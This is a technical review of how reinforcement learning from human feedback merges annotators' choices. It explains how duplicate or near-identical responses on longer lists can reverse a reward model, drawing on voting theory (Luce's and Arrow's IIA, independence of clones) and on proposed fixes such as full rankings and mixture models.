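# Duplicate responses in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how clone-sensitive aggregation produces egregious outputs, and the proposed safeguards

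## Preference training and the problem of duplicate options, up to 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards responses the second model scores highly. The method suits open-ended tasks because people can usually recognise a good answer far more easily than they can define one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as the main way in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their pretrained models more capable and controllable.

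The people who compare responses disagree with one another, so preference training needs a voting rule to merge their opinions into one score. Some voting rules can give a different result when one option appears on the ballot in several near-identical versions. This is only an occasional problem in elections, where there are few candidates and each party usually puts up one. When a language model writes the options, nothing limits duplicates in this way, and fifty samples may phrase the same answer in fifty ways. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the number of versions of an answer in the data reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference.

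### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts from a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and, usually, a smaller set of worked examples. The base model writes two responses to a given prompt $x$, and an annotator, typically a paid worker but possibly another model, picks the better one. Repeating this over many prompts gives a dataset of prompts, each with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Some developers instead show annotators more than two responses and ask for a favourite or a full ranking.

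The next stage fits a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters here. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of $\ln 3$, about 1.1, means that three annotators in four pick the higher-scoring response. Developers set the reward model's parameters by maximum likelihood: they look for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. That amounts to minimising the loss

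$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\right).$$

For a candidate set $\mathcal{Y}$ of any length, the same idea gives the logit model. Writing $r(y)$ for $r(x,y)$, an annotator who sees the whole list picks $y$ with probability

$$P(y \mid \mathcal{Y}) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{r(y')}},$$

and the Bradley-Terry model is this formula for lists of two. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, a paper whose first version appeared in 2023, use the general formula, which lets them compare training on pairs with training on longer lists.

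In the last stage the language model itself changes. Treat the model as a probability distribution $\pi$ over responses, and the base model as another, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

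The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for leaving the base model: KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and the number $\beta > 0$ sets how much that movement costs. (Halpern and colleagues write the weight as $1/\beta$, so in their notation a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty.) If nothing else constrains the model, the best $\pi$ has a simple form:

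$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This can strongly amplify opinion. For example, if the base model writes two responses equally often and three in four annotators prefer the first, the reward gap is $\ln 3$. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes the first response three times as often as the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to 1, so the response that a quarter of the annotators preferred almost never appears. Training amplifies errors in the reward model in the same way, which is why Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors can look minor at the scoring stage and still do damage afterwards.

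Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It avoids training a separate reward model by rearranging the last formula so that the ratio between the new model's probabilities and the base model's replaces the reward. Under the same assumptions, fitting these ratios directly to the annotators' choices leads to the same target.

### Why the fit is a vote

Preference training is usually interpreted statistically. Conitzer and colleagues note that RLHF methods assume a single true reward function, which annotators report with some noise. Under this interpretation, disagreement between annotators is measurement error.

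Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer a cautious answer to a medical question and 40 prefer a blunt one. The fitted gap is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41, whether all 100 lean mildly towards caution and often choose the other answer by mistake, or 60 firmly want caution and 40 firmly want bluntness. In the first case the gap estimates a shared opinion, but in the second there is no shared opinion to estimate. Because the loss function is the same in both cases, a developer who minimises it in the second settles a dispute between two groups, perhaps without noticing. Conitzer and colleagues call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed" form of preference aggregation.

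An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score, winner or distribution. Three notions from voting theory recur in the literature on RLHF. Plurality ranks options by how many people put them first. The Borda count ranks them by their average win rate against the other options. With three options, this gives the same ranking as having each voter give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, though one may not exist.

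Conitzer and colleagues give a set of 23 ballots that shows how much hangs on the rule:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Plurality elects B, which has nine first places. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. The alternative vote (also called instant runoff), which removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to their next choice, eliminates C and then elects A over B by 12 to 11. No option is a Condorcet winner, because A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Any of the three options can win depending on the voting rule, and the ballots alone do not determine which should.

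Reward modelling belongs somewhere on this list, and researchers have since tied it closely to the Borda count for pairwise data. Developers adopted that rule because it came with their statistical model, not because they had compared it with others. The model also included an assumption about duplicates that economists had been arguing over since 1960.

### Duplicates in the theory of choice

The assumption goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who set it out in a 1959 book, *Individual Choice Behavior*. It concerns the chance that a person picks one thing from a list. Luce proposed that the ratio between the chances of any two options should be the same whatever else is on the list. In symbols, for any two lists $S$ and $T$ that both contain $x$ and $y$,

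$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}.$$

Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It is called Luce's IIA here to distinguish it from Arrow's condition of the same name in voting theory. The logit model satisfies it automatically because every option on a list has the same denominator, which cancels and leaves the ratio $e^{r(x)}/e^{r(y)}$. A developer therefore cannot easily keep the logit formula and reject the assumption. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) also proves that when the variety of options is rich enough, only formulas of this type satisfy a closely related independence condition.

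The economist Gérard Debreu produced a counterexample within a year. In his example, listeners choose between a Debussy quartet and a recording of Beethoven's eighth symphony, and are then offered a second recording of the same symphony under a different conductor. The second recording should draw its listeners almost entirely from the first, but Luce's IIA requires the quartet and the first recording to lose the same proportion of their listeners. Later writers changed the example to a choice of transport involving a red bus and a blue bus, and specialists in the statistics of choice came to call the difficulty the duplicates problem.

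Gul and colleagues give a numerical version. A traveller chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time and does not care what colour the bus is. If three buses of different colours are offered along with the train, the natural prediction is 20% for each bus and 40% for the train. Under Luce's formula, the 60-40 split fixes the weights of each bus and the train at 3 to 2, so the train's share is $2/(3+3+3+2)$, or 18%. Adding two buses that differ only in colour has cut the train's share by more than half. The natural prediction does look odd if one treats the shares as a measure of desirability, because each bus is chosen more often than the train in a pair but less often when all four options are offered.

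Xu and colleagues adapted the example to language models, using three one-word responses that each guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half of the people love dogs and half love cats, so a logit model gives all three words the same reward. It therefore assigns each word a probability of 1/2 when the options are "dog" and "cat", and 1/3 when "feline" is added. Real dog lovers, who are half of the population, would still choose "dog", while the cat lovers, who have no reason to favour either word, would split evenly between "cat" and "feline", giving each a quarter. The true ratio of "dog" to "cat" therefore changes from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates Luce's IIA.

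The mistake comes from an assumption in the derivation of the logit formula. In the derivation that Xu and colleagues use, each response has a base reward common to everyone, and each person adds a private bonus drawn at random from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The person then picks the response with the highest total. The model draws the bonuses independently for every response, but someone with a large bonus for "cat" should have the same large bonus for "feline", since the words mean the same thing. The separate draws give the cat side two chances to have the highest total, while the dog side has one.

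Economists have proposed several fixes. In one, from Gul and colleagues, the chooser first picks an attribute, such as travelling by bus, and then picks among the options that share it. With a weight of 3 on buses and 2 on trains, the chooser takes a bus 60% of the time however many buses there are, and the buses divide that share among themselves. Older fixes include Tversky's 1972 model of elimination by aspects and the nested logit models commonly used in transport research. All of these models require specifying which options belong together, but Gul and colleagues caution that whether two things are duplicates depends on the chooser. A traveller who cares about colour has a real choice between a red bus and a yellow one, even if the buses are mechanically identical. Similarly, two paraphrases of an answer may be interchangeable for most annotators but quite different for one who cares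 about tone.

### Duplicates on the ballot

In 1934 Oregon elected its governor by plurality. Charles Martin, a Democrat, won with 116,677 votes. Two Republicans, Peter Zimmerman (who ran as an independent) and Joe Dunne, received 95,519 and 86,923, together around three-fifths of the total. Either Republican would likely have beaten Martin in a two-way race, though this isn't certain because nobody asked their supporters for a second choice. Voting theorists call this pattern vote splitting.

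An obvious response is to require that third candidates never affect how two others compare. The economist Kenneth Arrow set out a requirement of this kind in 1951, and it is the other condition called IIA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states it using two sets of rankings by the same people over the same options. If each person orders $x$ and $y$ the same way in both sets, the two collective rankings must also order $x$ and $y$ the same way.

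Two sets of three rankings from that entry show what the condition excludes. In the first set, three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. In the second, the same people rank them BAC, CAB and BCA. Only B has moved, so each person's order of A and C is unchanged. Under the Borda count, all three options tie at three points in the first set, but in the second C has three points and A has two. The Borda count therefore violates Arrow's IIA, because moving B changes the result between A and C. Pairwise majority voting satisfies the condition, because it compares A and C using only each person's order of those two. But in the first set it produces a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

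Arrow proved that this kind of trade-off is general. Suppose a rule takes any combination of individual rankings of more than two options and always returns a proper collective ranking, without cycles. Suppose also that it ranks $x$ above $y$ whenever everyone strictly prefers $x$ to $y$. If such a rule satisfies Arrow's IIA, it is a dictatorship, meaning that the collective ranking always follows the strict preferences of one particular person. The conditions can be met together without a dictatorship if preferences are restricted in certain ways. For example, if all annotators cared only about the length of a response, and each liked responses less the further they were from some ideal length, majority voting among an odd number of them would give a proper ranking, by a result that Duncan Black published in 1948. Preferences in general are not restricted in this way, and the usual lesson,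 as Conitzer and colleagues state it, is to weaken IIA and let the comparison of two options depend in part on preferences about others.

It is not clear that much is lost by giving up Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks on how little anyone has said in its defence over the decades. It also reports Gerry Mackie's objection that, in the American presidential election of 2000, IIA would bar a rule from using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader when ranking Al Gore against George W. Bush. Nader was on the ballot, so those opinions are hardly irrelevant in the ordinary sense. People object to the Oregon result for the narrower reason that two similar candidates hurt each other's chances.

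Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, isolated that narrower complaint. The paper opens with Tideman's account of running for class treasurer at age twelve against a girl called Michelle. After a quick calculation, Tideman nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

The definition of clones that follows is exact. A group of two or more candidates, though fewer than all of them, is a set of clones if no voter ranks any outside candidate between two members of the group or level with one of them. A voting rule has independence of clones (IoC) if it meets two conditions whenever clones are on the ballot:

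1. Taking one clone off the ballot never changes whether the set it belongs to contains a winner.
2. A candidate outside the set wins if and only if that candidate still wins after any one of the clones leaves the ballot.

Under these conditions, clones cannot help or hurt their own side or change which of two outsiders wins. The conditions do not restrict which clone wins, but a stronger property, composition consistency, does. Clones are defined only by how voters rank them, so two candidates can be clones without resembling each other, and two near-copies are not clones if even one voter ranks an outsider between them.

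Plurality fails the test by punishing the side that has duplicates, as the Oregon case suggests. The Borda count can fail by rewarding that side. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B. With only those two on the ballot, A wins. Now add B′, a slightly worse copy of B that every voter ranks just below it. A beats each rival with 60% of the vote, so its average is 0.6. B gets only 40% against A but 100% against B′, so its average is 0.7 and it wins, even though a clear majority prefers A. This result depends on voters agreeing that B′ is the worse copy. If they split evenly between B and B′, both average 0.45 and A still wins. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, helps explain the mechanism. The Borda count satisfies a relaxed version of Arrow's IIA, in which the comparison of two options may also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. In this example, B′ falls between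 B and A only on the ballots of the 40 voters who prefer B, so it increases B's lead over A on those ballots.

Tideman examined 13 existing rules and found only two that pass. The best known of the 13, with Tideman's own proposal added at the end, fared as follows:

| Rule | How it picks a winner | Independent of clones? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | No |
| Borda count | Highest average rate of winning | No |
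| Copeland | Most head-to-head majority wins | No |
| Kemeny (Tideman's "Condorcet" rule) | Top of the ranking that best fits the head-to-head votes | No |
| Coombs | Drops the option with most last places, repeatedly | No |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat, head to head | Only for clones in pairs |
| Alternative vote | Drops the option with fewest first places, repeatedly | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Keeps majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | Yes, with suitable tie-breaking |

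The alternative vote passes because, when a clone drops out, the next name on each of its ballots is another clone, if any remain, so the group's votes stay together until one member holds them all. Zimmerman would have won in Oregon if the state had used this rule and every Dunne voter had ranked Zimmerman second. However, the alternative vote can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, and a candidate can lose because a voter ranked that candidate higher. The other rule to pass, Thomas Schwartz's GOCHA rule, avoids those two faults but declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top.

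Tideman was dissatisfied with both and proposed ranked pairs. On the 23 ballots above, it keeps C over A (15 to 8) and B over C (13 to 10), skips A over B (12 to 11) because that would create a cycle, and elects B. The 1987 paper showed independence of clones only for cases without certain ties. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule*, removed this limitation with a particular way of breaking ties.

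A simpler approach is to identify clones first, hold a contest among them, remove all but the winner, and then apply any voting rule. Tideman considered this and rejected it. A few altered ballots can decide whether a group counts as a set of clones, and the procedure switches abruptly from one counting method to another at that boundary. The map from votes to winners therefore has what the paper calls "ragged edges". This objection is partly aesthetic in an election, but it is more serious for text, where exact clones are rare and near-copies are common.

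### One name for two conditions

Luce is partly responsible for the confusion between the two forms of IIA. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) quotes him describing the choice axiom as a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle, and notes that the formal relation between the two long remained elusive. The paper establishes a link by showing that, in a general form of Luce's model where some options may have no chance of being chosen, the options a person might choose are always the best ones by some fixed preference. But this result is about the consistency of a single chooser and does not cover merging the opinions of many people. Ray, who compared several versions of IIA in 1973, put Luce's "in a different category altogether".

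Luce's IIA describes how people choose, and it is false where duplicates exist. Arrow's IIA and independence of clones are requirements that one might impose on an aggregation rule, so no observation of voters could refute them. Arrow's IIA, in its standard form, compares cases with the same options but different opinions, while independence of clones compares cases with the same opinions but different options. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy his IIA if it ranks three or more options, handles every combination of preferences, respects unanimity and has no dictator. Independence of clones can be satisfied, and the alternative vote and ranked pairs both do so.

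Mixing these up leads to bad advice. Someone who hears that RLHF goes wrong because it "assumes IIA" might wrongly conclude that the remedy is a rule that satisfies IIA, or that Arrow proved the problem insoluble. Xu and colleagues object to a false description of annotators. The natural requirement for the aggregation rule is the modest condition about clones, which some ordinary voting rules already meet.

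The pet example shows how the logit model's false description of people interacts with plurality's flaw. If 55 of 100 people love cats, 45 love dogs, and each picks a favourite word, "cat" beats "dog" by 55 to 45. If "feline" is added to the list, the cat lovers split 28 to 27 and "dog" comes first with 45. The people have behaved sensibly, but plurality has failed the test of clones. If they had obeyed Luce's IIA instead, "dog" would have dropped to 29%, with "cat" and "feline" at about 35.5% each, so "cat" would still be ahead of "dog". Among such people, a duplicate could never reverse the order of two existing options. The logit model describes people who choose this way, so a developer who fits it to lists containing "dog", "cat" and "feline" will read 45 choices against 28 as clear evidence that people like dogs better.

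## The 2023 finding that longer lists of responses can reverse a reward model

In December 2023 Xu and colleagues, at Stanford and Google DeepMind, showed that this misreading can persist in the finished language model. When annotators pick a favourite from three or more responses, ordinary preference training can produce a model that almost always writes the kind of answer most people like less. If the same people compare the same kinds of answer two at a time, training produces a model that writes the kind most people prefer.

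### A split vote among three responses

The simplest example in the paper has three responses. Sixty per cent of people like $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally and see no value in $y_3$, while the other 40% like only $y_3$. Every annotator sees all three and picks one. The majority splits evenly, so the choice shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit model with a free score for each response can match these shares exactly, and maximum likelihood makes it do so:

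$$\frac{e^{r(y_3)}}{e^{r(y_1)}} = \frac{0.4}{0.3}, \qquad r(y_3) - r(y_1) = \ln\tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.29.$$

The reward model therefore gives its highest score to the response that 60% of people don't want. If the annotators had seen only $y_2$ and $y_3$, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and the fitted gap would have been $\ln(3/2)$, about 0.41, in favour of $y_2$. Adding $y_1$ to the list reversed the order of the other two, although no annotator's preference between them changed.

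On any fixed list, the same fit makes each response's reward equal to the logarithm of its choice share, plus a constant. Ranking responses by reward therefore gives the same order as plurality, which ranks them by first choices, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are in the same position as the two Republicans in Oregon. More annotators or a larger reward model wouldn't help, because the fit is already perfect. A developer who tested the reward model on new annotators choosing from the same list would find its predictions as accurate as possible.

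### The condition for a reversal

Real lists vary, because the base model samples the responses on them. Xu and colleagues model this variation with two kinds of response and two kinds of person. Each person values only one kind of response and picks at random among the responses of that kind on the list. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the more popular kind, $z$ the probability that the base model writes that kind, and $n$ the length of the list. The reward model fits two scores, one for each kind of response.

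Suppose training begins with the two scores equal. The logit model then gives every response the same probability of being chosen, so on a list of $n$ responses, $m$ of them popular, the probability that a popular one is chosen is $m/n$. If annotators choose the popular kind more often than this on average, training first raises its score relative to the other; if they choose it less often, training lowers it. Because the loss is convex in the gap between the scores, the final gap has the same sign as this first change.

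Lists that contain only one kind of response have no influence, since the prediction on them is bound to be right. On a mixed list, annotators choose the popular kind with probability $p$, whatever $m$ is. The outcome therefore depends on whether $p$ is above or below the average of $m/n$ over mixed lists. Over all lists that average is $z$. A list is entirely popular with probability $z^n$ and entirely unpopular with probability $(1-z)^n$. Taking out both cases and rescaling gives

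$$F(z) = \frac{z - z^n}{1 - z^n - (1-z)^n}.$$

When $p$ is above $F(z)$, the popular kind gets the higher score. Xu and colleagues prove that when $p$ is below $F(z)$ and lists have at least three responses, the trained model's probability of writing the popular kind tends to zero as the dataset grows.

If the base model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, the majority needed to avoid a reversal is:

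| Responses on each list | $F(0.8)$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.663 |
| 5 | 0.703 |
| 10 | 0.776 |
| Very many | 0.800 |

With pairs, the threshold is one half for every $z$, because a mixed pair always has one response of each kind, so any majority is enough. With three responses, the formula simplifies to $(1+z)/3$, which is 0.6 here. The paper's simulations use $p = 0.6$, so at length three they are exactly at the threshold, a case the theorem does not cover. The formula implies that the gap shrinks to zero there and that sampling noise determines its sign in any one run. With four or more responses, a 60% majority loses.

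The threshold rises with $z$, so, oddly, a better base model can make it harder for the majority to prevail. If the base model writes the popular kind half the time, the threshold is one half at every list length, and any majority prevails. If the model improves until it writes that kind 80% of the time, a list of four requires a majority of about two in three, because more good answers appear on each list and split the votes.

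$F(z)$ is also below $z$ whenever $z$ is above one half, so a reversal requires the base model to write the popular kind more often than the share of people who prefer it. This condition is not unusual, since preference training is meant to produce it. If a base model starts in line with the population, with $z$ and $p$ both at 0.6, and each list has four responses, the threshold is 0.557 and the first round of training correctly favours the popular kind. If that round raises $z$ to 0.9 and the developer samples new lists from the improved model, the threshold rises to 0.709, above $p$, and the second round favours the less popular kind. Xu and colleagues did not test repeated rounds, but their formula implies this result.

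DPO fails under the same condition, since it arrives at the same language model whenever a best-fitting reward exists. (Two other methods in the paper, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, can go wrong even on pairs.)

### How far the model moves

Xu and colleagues checked the theory with simulations, using 10 popular responses and 100 unpopular ones. The base model wrote the popular kind 80% of the time, and 60% of simulated people preferred it. Each plot averaged 100 independent runs. With pairs and enough data, both standard reward learning and DPO produced models that consistently wrote the popular kind, but with larger lists, both produced models that consistently wrote the unpopular kind. The unequal numbers of responses did not cause this reversal, because $F$ depends only on how often each kind appears.

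The collapse is complete partly because of how the paper sets the penalty for leaving the base model. The penalty's nominal weight is 1, but the objective multiplies the average reward by the number of recorded choices, so the penalty becomes negligible as data accumulate. This is equivalent to $\beta$ shrinking towards zero in the notation used earlier. A fixed $\beta$ limits the damage. For lists of four at the paper's settings, solving the fitting equation gives a reward gap of about 0.30 in favour of the unpopular kind. With $\beta = 1$, that lowers the popular kind's share of the output only from 80% to 75%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share falls to 17%, whereas training on pairs would have raised it to 99.6%. A developer who keeps the model close to its starting point might see only a small loss of quality and not suspect the list format.

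### The Oppenheimer experiment

In the simulations, people are exactly indifferent between responses of the same kind. To see whether something similar happens with real text, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on answers to a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" They sampled the answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both typically answered no, but GPT-3.5 usually did so in one short sentence, while GPT-4 added some background about the physicist.

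GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each query, the researchers told it that it wanted either to get a concise answer (with probability 0.3) or to learn more about the question (with probability 0.7). The first instruction usually led it to pick a GPT-3.5 answer, and the second a GPT-4 answer. Each of the two training sets had 800 queries. One set had one answer per query from each model, and the other had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

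The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both formats, which clearly violates Luce's IIA. If a single GPT-4 answer wins 70% of the time, Luce's condition gives each GPT-4 answer 7/3 the weight of the GPT-3.5 answer, so three of them together should win 87.5% of the time.

The reward model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with an added scoring layer. The researchers trained it for 150 steps of 16 queries, or three passes through the data, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs matched the annotators' choices about 70% of the time, which is roughly the best possible when 30% of annotators want the other kind of answer. It almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The model trained on lists of four matched the annotators' choices less than half the time, which is worse than guessing,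 and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

The explanation is a division. Three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, while the lone GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. A logit model fitted to these shares gives GPT-3.5 an advantage of $\ln(9/7)$, or 0.25, and predicts that it will win 56% of head-to-head comparisons. (The paper's own illustration of this step has the direction wrong. It starts with an annotator who picks a concise answer over one informative answer with probability 2/5, and has IIA raise that to 2/3 when two more informative answers join the list. Luce's IIA would lower it to 2/11. The figure of 2/3 comes from starting with the longer list and predicting the pair, which is the task the reward model faced in the test.)

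The reversal also depended on the makeup of the lists. GPT-4 answers made up three quarters of each list, so they needed more than 75% support and had 70%. With two GPT-4 answers instead of three, each would have received 35%, and the reward model should have ranked them correctly. The experiment shows that a reward model of practical size makes the predicted mistake in conditions just past the threshold, but not how often training data meet those conditions.

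The experiment has other limits. Xu and colleagues report results for only one prompt, though they say other prompts gave similar results. They used a language model in place of human annotators, fixed the mix of answers on each list by hand, and did not use the reward model to train a chatbot. Choices from longer lists do occur in practice. The paper gives the example of software that suggests several messages to a human agent, who sends one of them. The agent's choice can then serve as training data.

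### Changing the question

Xu and colleagues left repairs to future work but mentioned the possibility of converting a choice from a list into several pairwise choices. The obvious conversion records a win for the chosen response over each of the others, but this does not help in the three-response example. Out of 100 annotators, 30 choose $y_1$, which records 30 wins over $y_3$, and 40 choose $y_3$, which records 40 wins over $y_1$. The Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs still puts $y_3$ ahead by $\ln(4/3)$. On any fixed list, a response beats each other response once for every annotator who chooses it, so the fitted rewards are again the logarithms of the choice shares.

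Sampled lists have the same problem. When an annotator chooses a popular response from a mixed list with $m$ popular responses, the conversion records $n-m$ wins for the popular kind over the unpopular kind. When an annotator chooses an unpopular response, it records $m$ wins the other way. Averaged over mixed lists, the popular kind comes out ahead only if

$$p\,(1 - F(z)) > (1-p)\,F(z),$$

which is the condition $p > F(z)$ again. The data now look like ordinary pairwise comparisons, but the threshold hasn't moved.

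A person who chooses $y_1$ also prefers $y_2$ to $y_3$, but the conversion omits this preference because a single choice doesn't record it. A complete ranking would. If the 60% rank $y_3$ last, the 40% rank it first, and both groups order $y_1$ and $y_2$ at random, then $y_1$ and $y_2$ each beat $y_3$ by 60 to 40. The fitted gap is $\ln(3/2)$ in favour of the popular responses, the same as if annotators had seen only pairs. It doesn't depend on the length of the list or the base model's habits.

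Annotators may not need to rank everything. Applied to the Oppenheimer lists, with 100 annotators who are indifferent between answers of the same kind, different amounts of ranking give these totals for pairs that set the two kinds against each other:

| What each annotator gives | Wins for GPT-4 answers | Wins for GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | 70 | 90 |
| First and second choice | 140 | 90 |
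| Complete ranking | 210 | 90 |

Adding a second choice restores the right order here but understates the majority. Only the complete ranking recovers the true 70-30 split.

Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of several responses per prompt and split them into all possible pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe this conversion as common. This conversion would have protected InstructGPT from the error that Xu and colleagues found, but it does not fully protect against duplicates, because pairwise data introduce the Borda count's own sensitivity to clones.

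Tang and Feng instead trained directly on choices from lists. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one of their training objectives was the list form of DPO that Xu and colleagues had warned about. For one of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on the favourite of five responses gave a 48% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Ordinary DPO on pairs gave 40%. After a correction for answer length, both scored 41%. DPO on all the pairs implied by a first and second choice did worse, with 38% before the correction and 33% after it.

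These results don't contradict the 2023 finding, because Tang and Feng took all their feedback from a single reward model. That model's scores determine the best response on every list, so there are no opposing groups to split the vote. Their benchmarks suggest that longer lists can be useful when evaluators agree, and that splitting rankings into pairs may have a drawback. They don't show what happens when people disagree.

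Tang and Feng's most successful objective also shows that dropping Luce's IIA is not enough. It comes from a model that still assumes everyone shares one central ranking and departs from it by chance. A response's chance of being chosen falls by a constant factor for each response on the list that ranks above it. The ratio between two responses' chances therefore depends on how many others rank between them, which violates Luce's IIA. But the central ranking that best fits the shares 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 still puts $y_3$ first, because the likelihood is highest when responses are ranked by choice share.

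### Modelling the groups

A more direct repair is to let the choice model contain different types of annotator. Each type has its own reward function and chooses by the logit formula, and the model averages the types' choice probabilities according to their size:

$$P(y \mid \mathcal{Y}) = \sum_{k} w_k \, \frac{e^{r_k(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{r_k(y')}}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of annotators of type $k$. Each type obeys Luce's IIA, but the average generally doesn't, because the denominators differ between types and so don't cancel.

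Suppose that everyone in the 60-40 population, when offered one response of each kind, picks their own kind nine times in ten. Given $y_2$ and $y_3$, the population picks $y_2$ 58% of the time. When $y_1$ is added to the list, $y_2$ falls to 32% and $y_3$ only to 36%, because $y_1$ takes most of its support from people who would otherwise have chosen $y_2$. A single logit model can't produce both results, but the mixture can with two types. The mixture also shows that 60% of people prefer the first kind, so the larger share for $y_3$ on the longer list is no longer misleading.

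Some sensitivity to duplicates remains within each type. In this example, the majority's chance of picking $y_3$ falls from 10% to about 5% when $y_1$ is added to the list, as Luce's IIA requires. This matters little when preferences are strong but could matter more when they are weak.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, train a mixture of this kind without knowing which annotators belong to which type. They start with several copies of a language model, one for each supposed type, and alternate between two steps. They first estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, based on how well each copy predicts that annotator's choices. They then retrain every copy with DPO on all the data, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to its type. The developer has to choose the number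 of types, and the procedure can settle on a poor solution from a bad starting point.

Whether this can work depends on the format of the questions. Suppose half of the annotators have one set of tastes and the other half have exactly the opposite. Every pairwise comparison then comes out at 50-50. A population with no preferences gives the same data, so if each person answers only one question, the two populations can't be told apart, however many people answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result, that without information about which annotator made which choice, no M-estimator (a standard class of estimator) can consistently recover how much annotators' rewards differ.

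One choice from three responses per person can be enough to tell a divided population from an indifferent one, as an example with duplicates suggests. Suppose people choose among two versions of one answer and one version of its opposite. In the divided population, if tastes are strong, the two versions get a quarter of the choices each and the opposite answer gets half. In the indifferent population, each response gets a third. The split vote misleads a single logit model, but in a model with types it is evidence that the types exist.

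The theorem behind this comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. It assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance or style, and that people differ only in the weights. The features of the responses offered must vary enough and must not depend on who is answering, and the distribution of weights must not have extremely heavy tails. Chidambaram and colleagues note that many pairwise choices from one person would also reveal that person's weights, but the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model.

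They tested the difference on a version of Mistral 7B, using 990 short phrases that describe personality traits. Simulated users came in three types, two of which had exactly opposite tastes, and each user made one choice. The table gives the share of test comparisons that the best-matching model got right for each type:

| Training | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model | 53% | 51% | 67% |
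| Mixture, choices from pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Mixture, choices from three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate models, types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three responses improved accuracy for the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, and slightly reduced it for the third. Accuracy was still far below what training achieves when the types are known. Because the experiment used simulated users and short phrases, it tests the principle more than it tests a method for chatbots.

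A developer who wants one model must also decide how to balance the several reward functions that a mixture produces. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret, which is the most that any type loses compared with having a model trained for it alone. In the two-kind example, with no penalty for leaving the base model, a model trained under that rule would write each kind of answer half the time. It would do the same if the population were divided 90-10. The rule resists duplicates partly because it ignores the size of the groups, so someone who wants the majority's preference to prevail would need a different rule.

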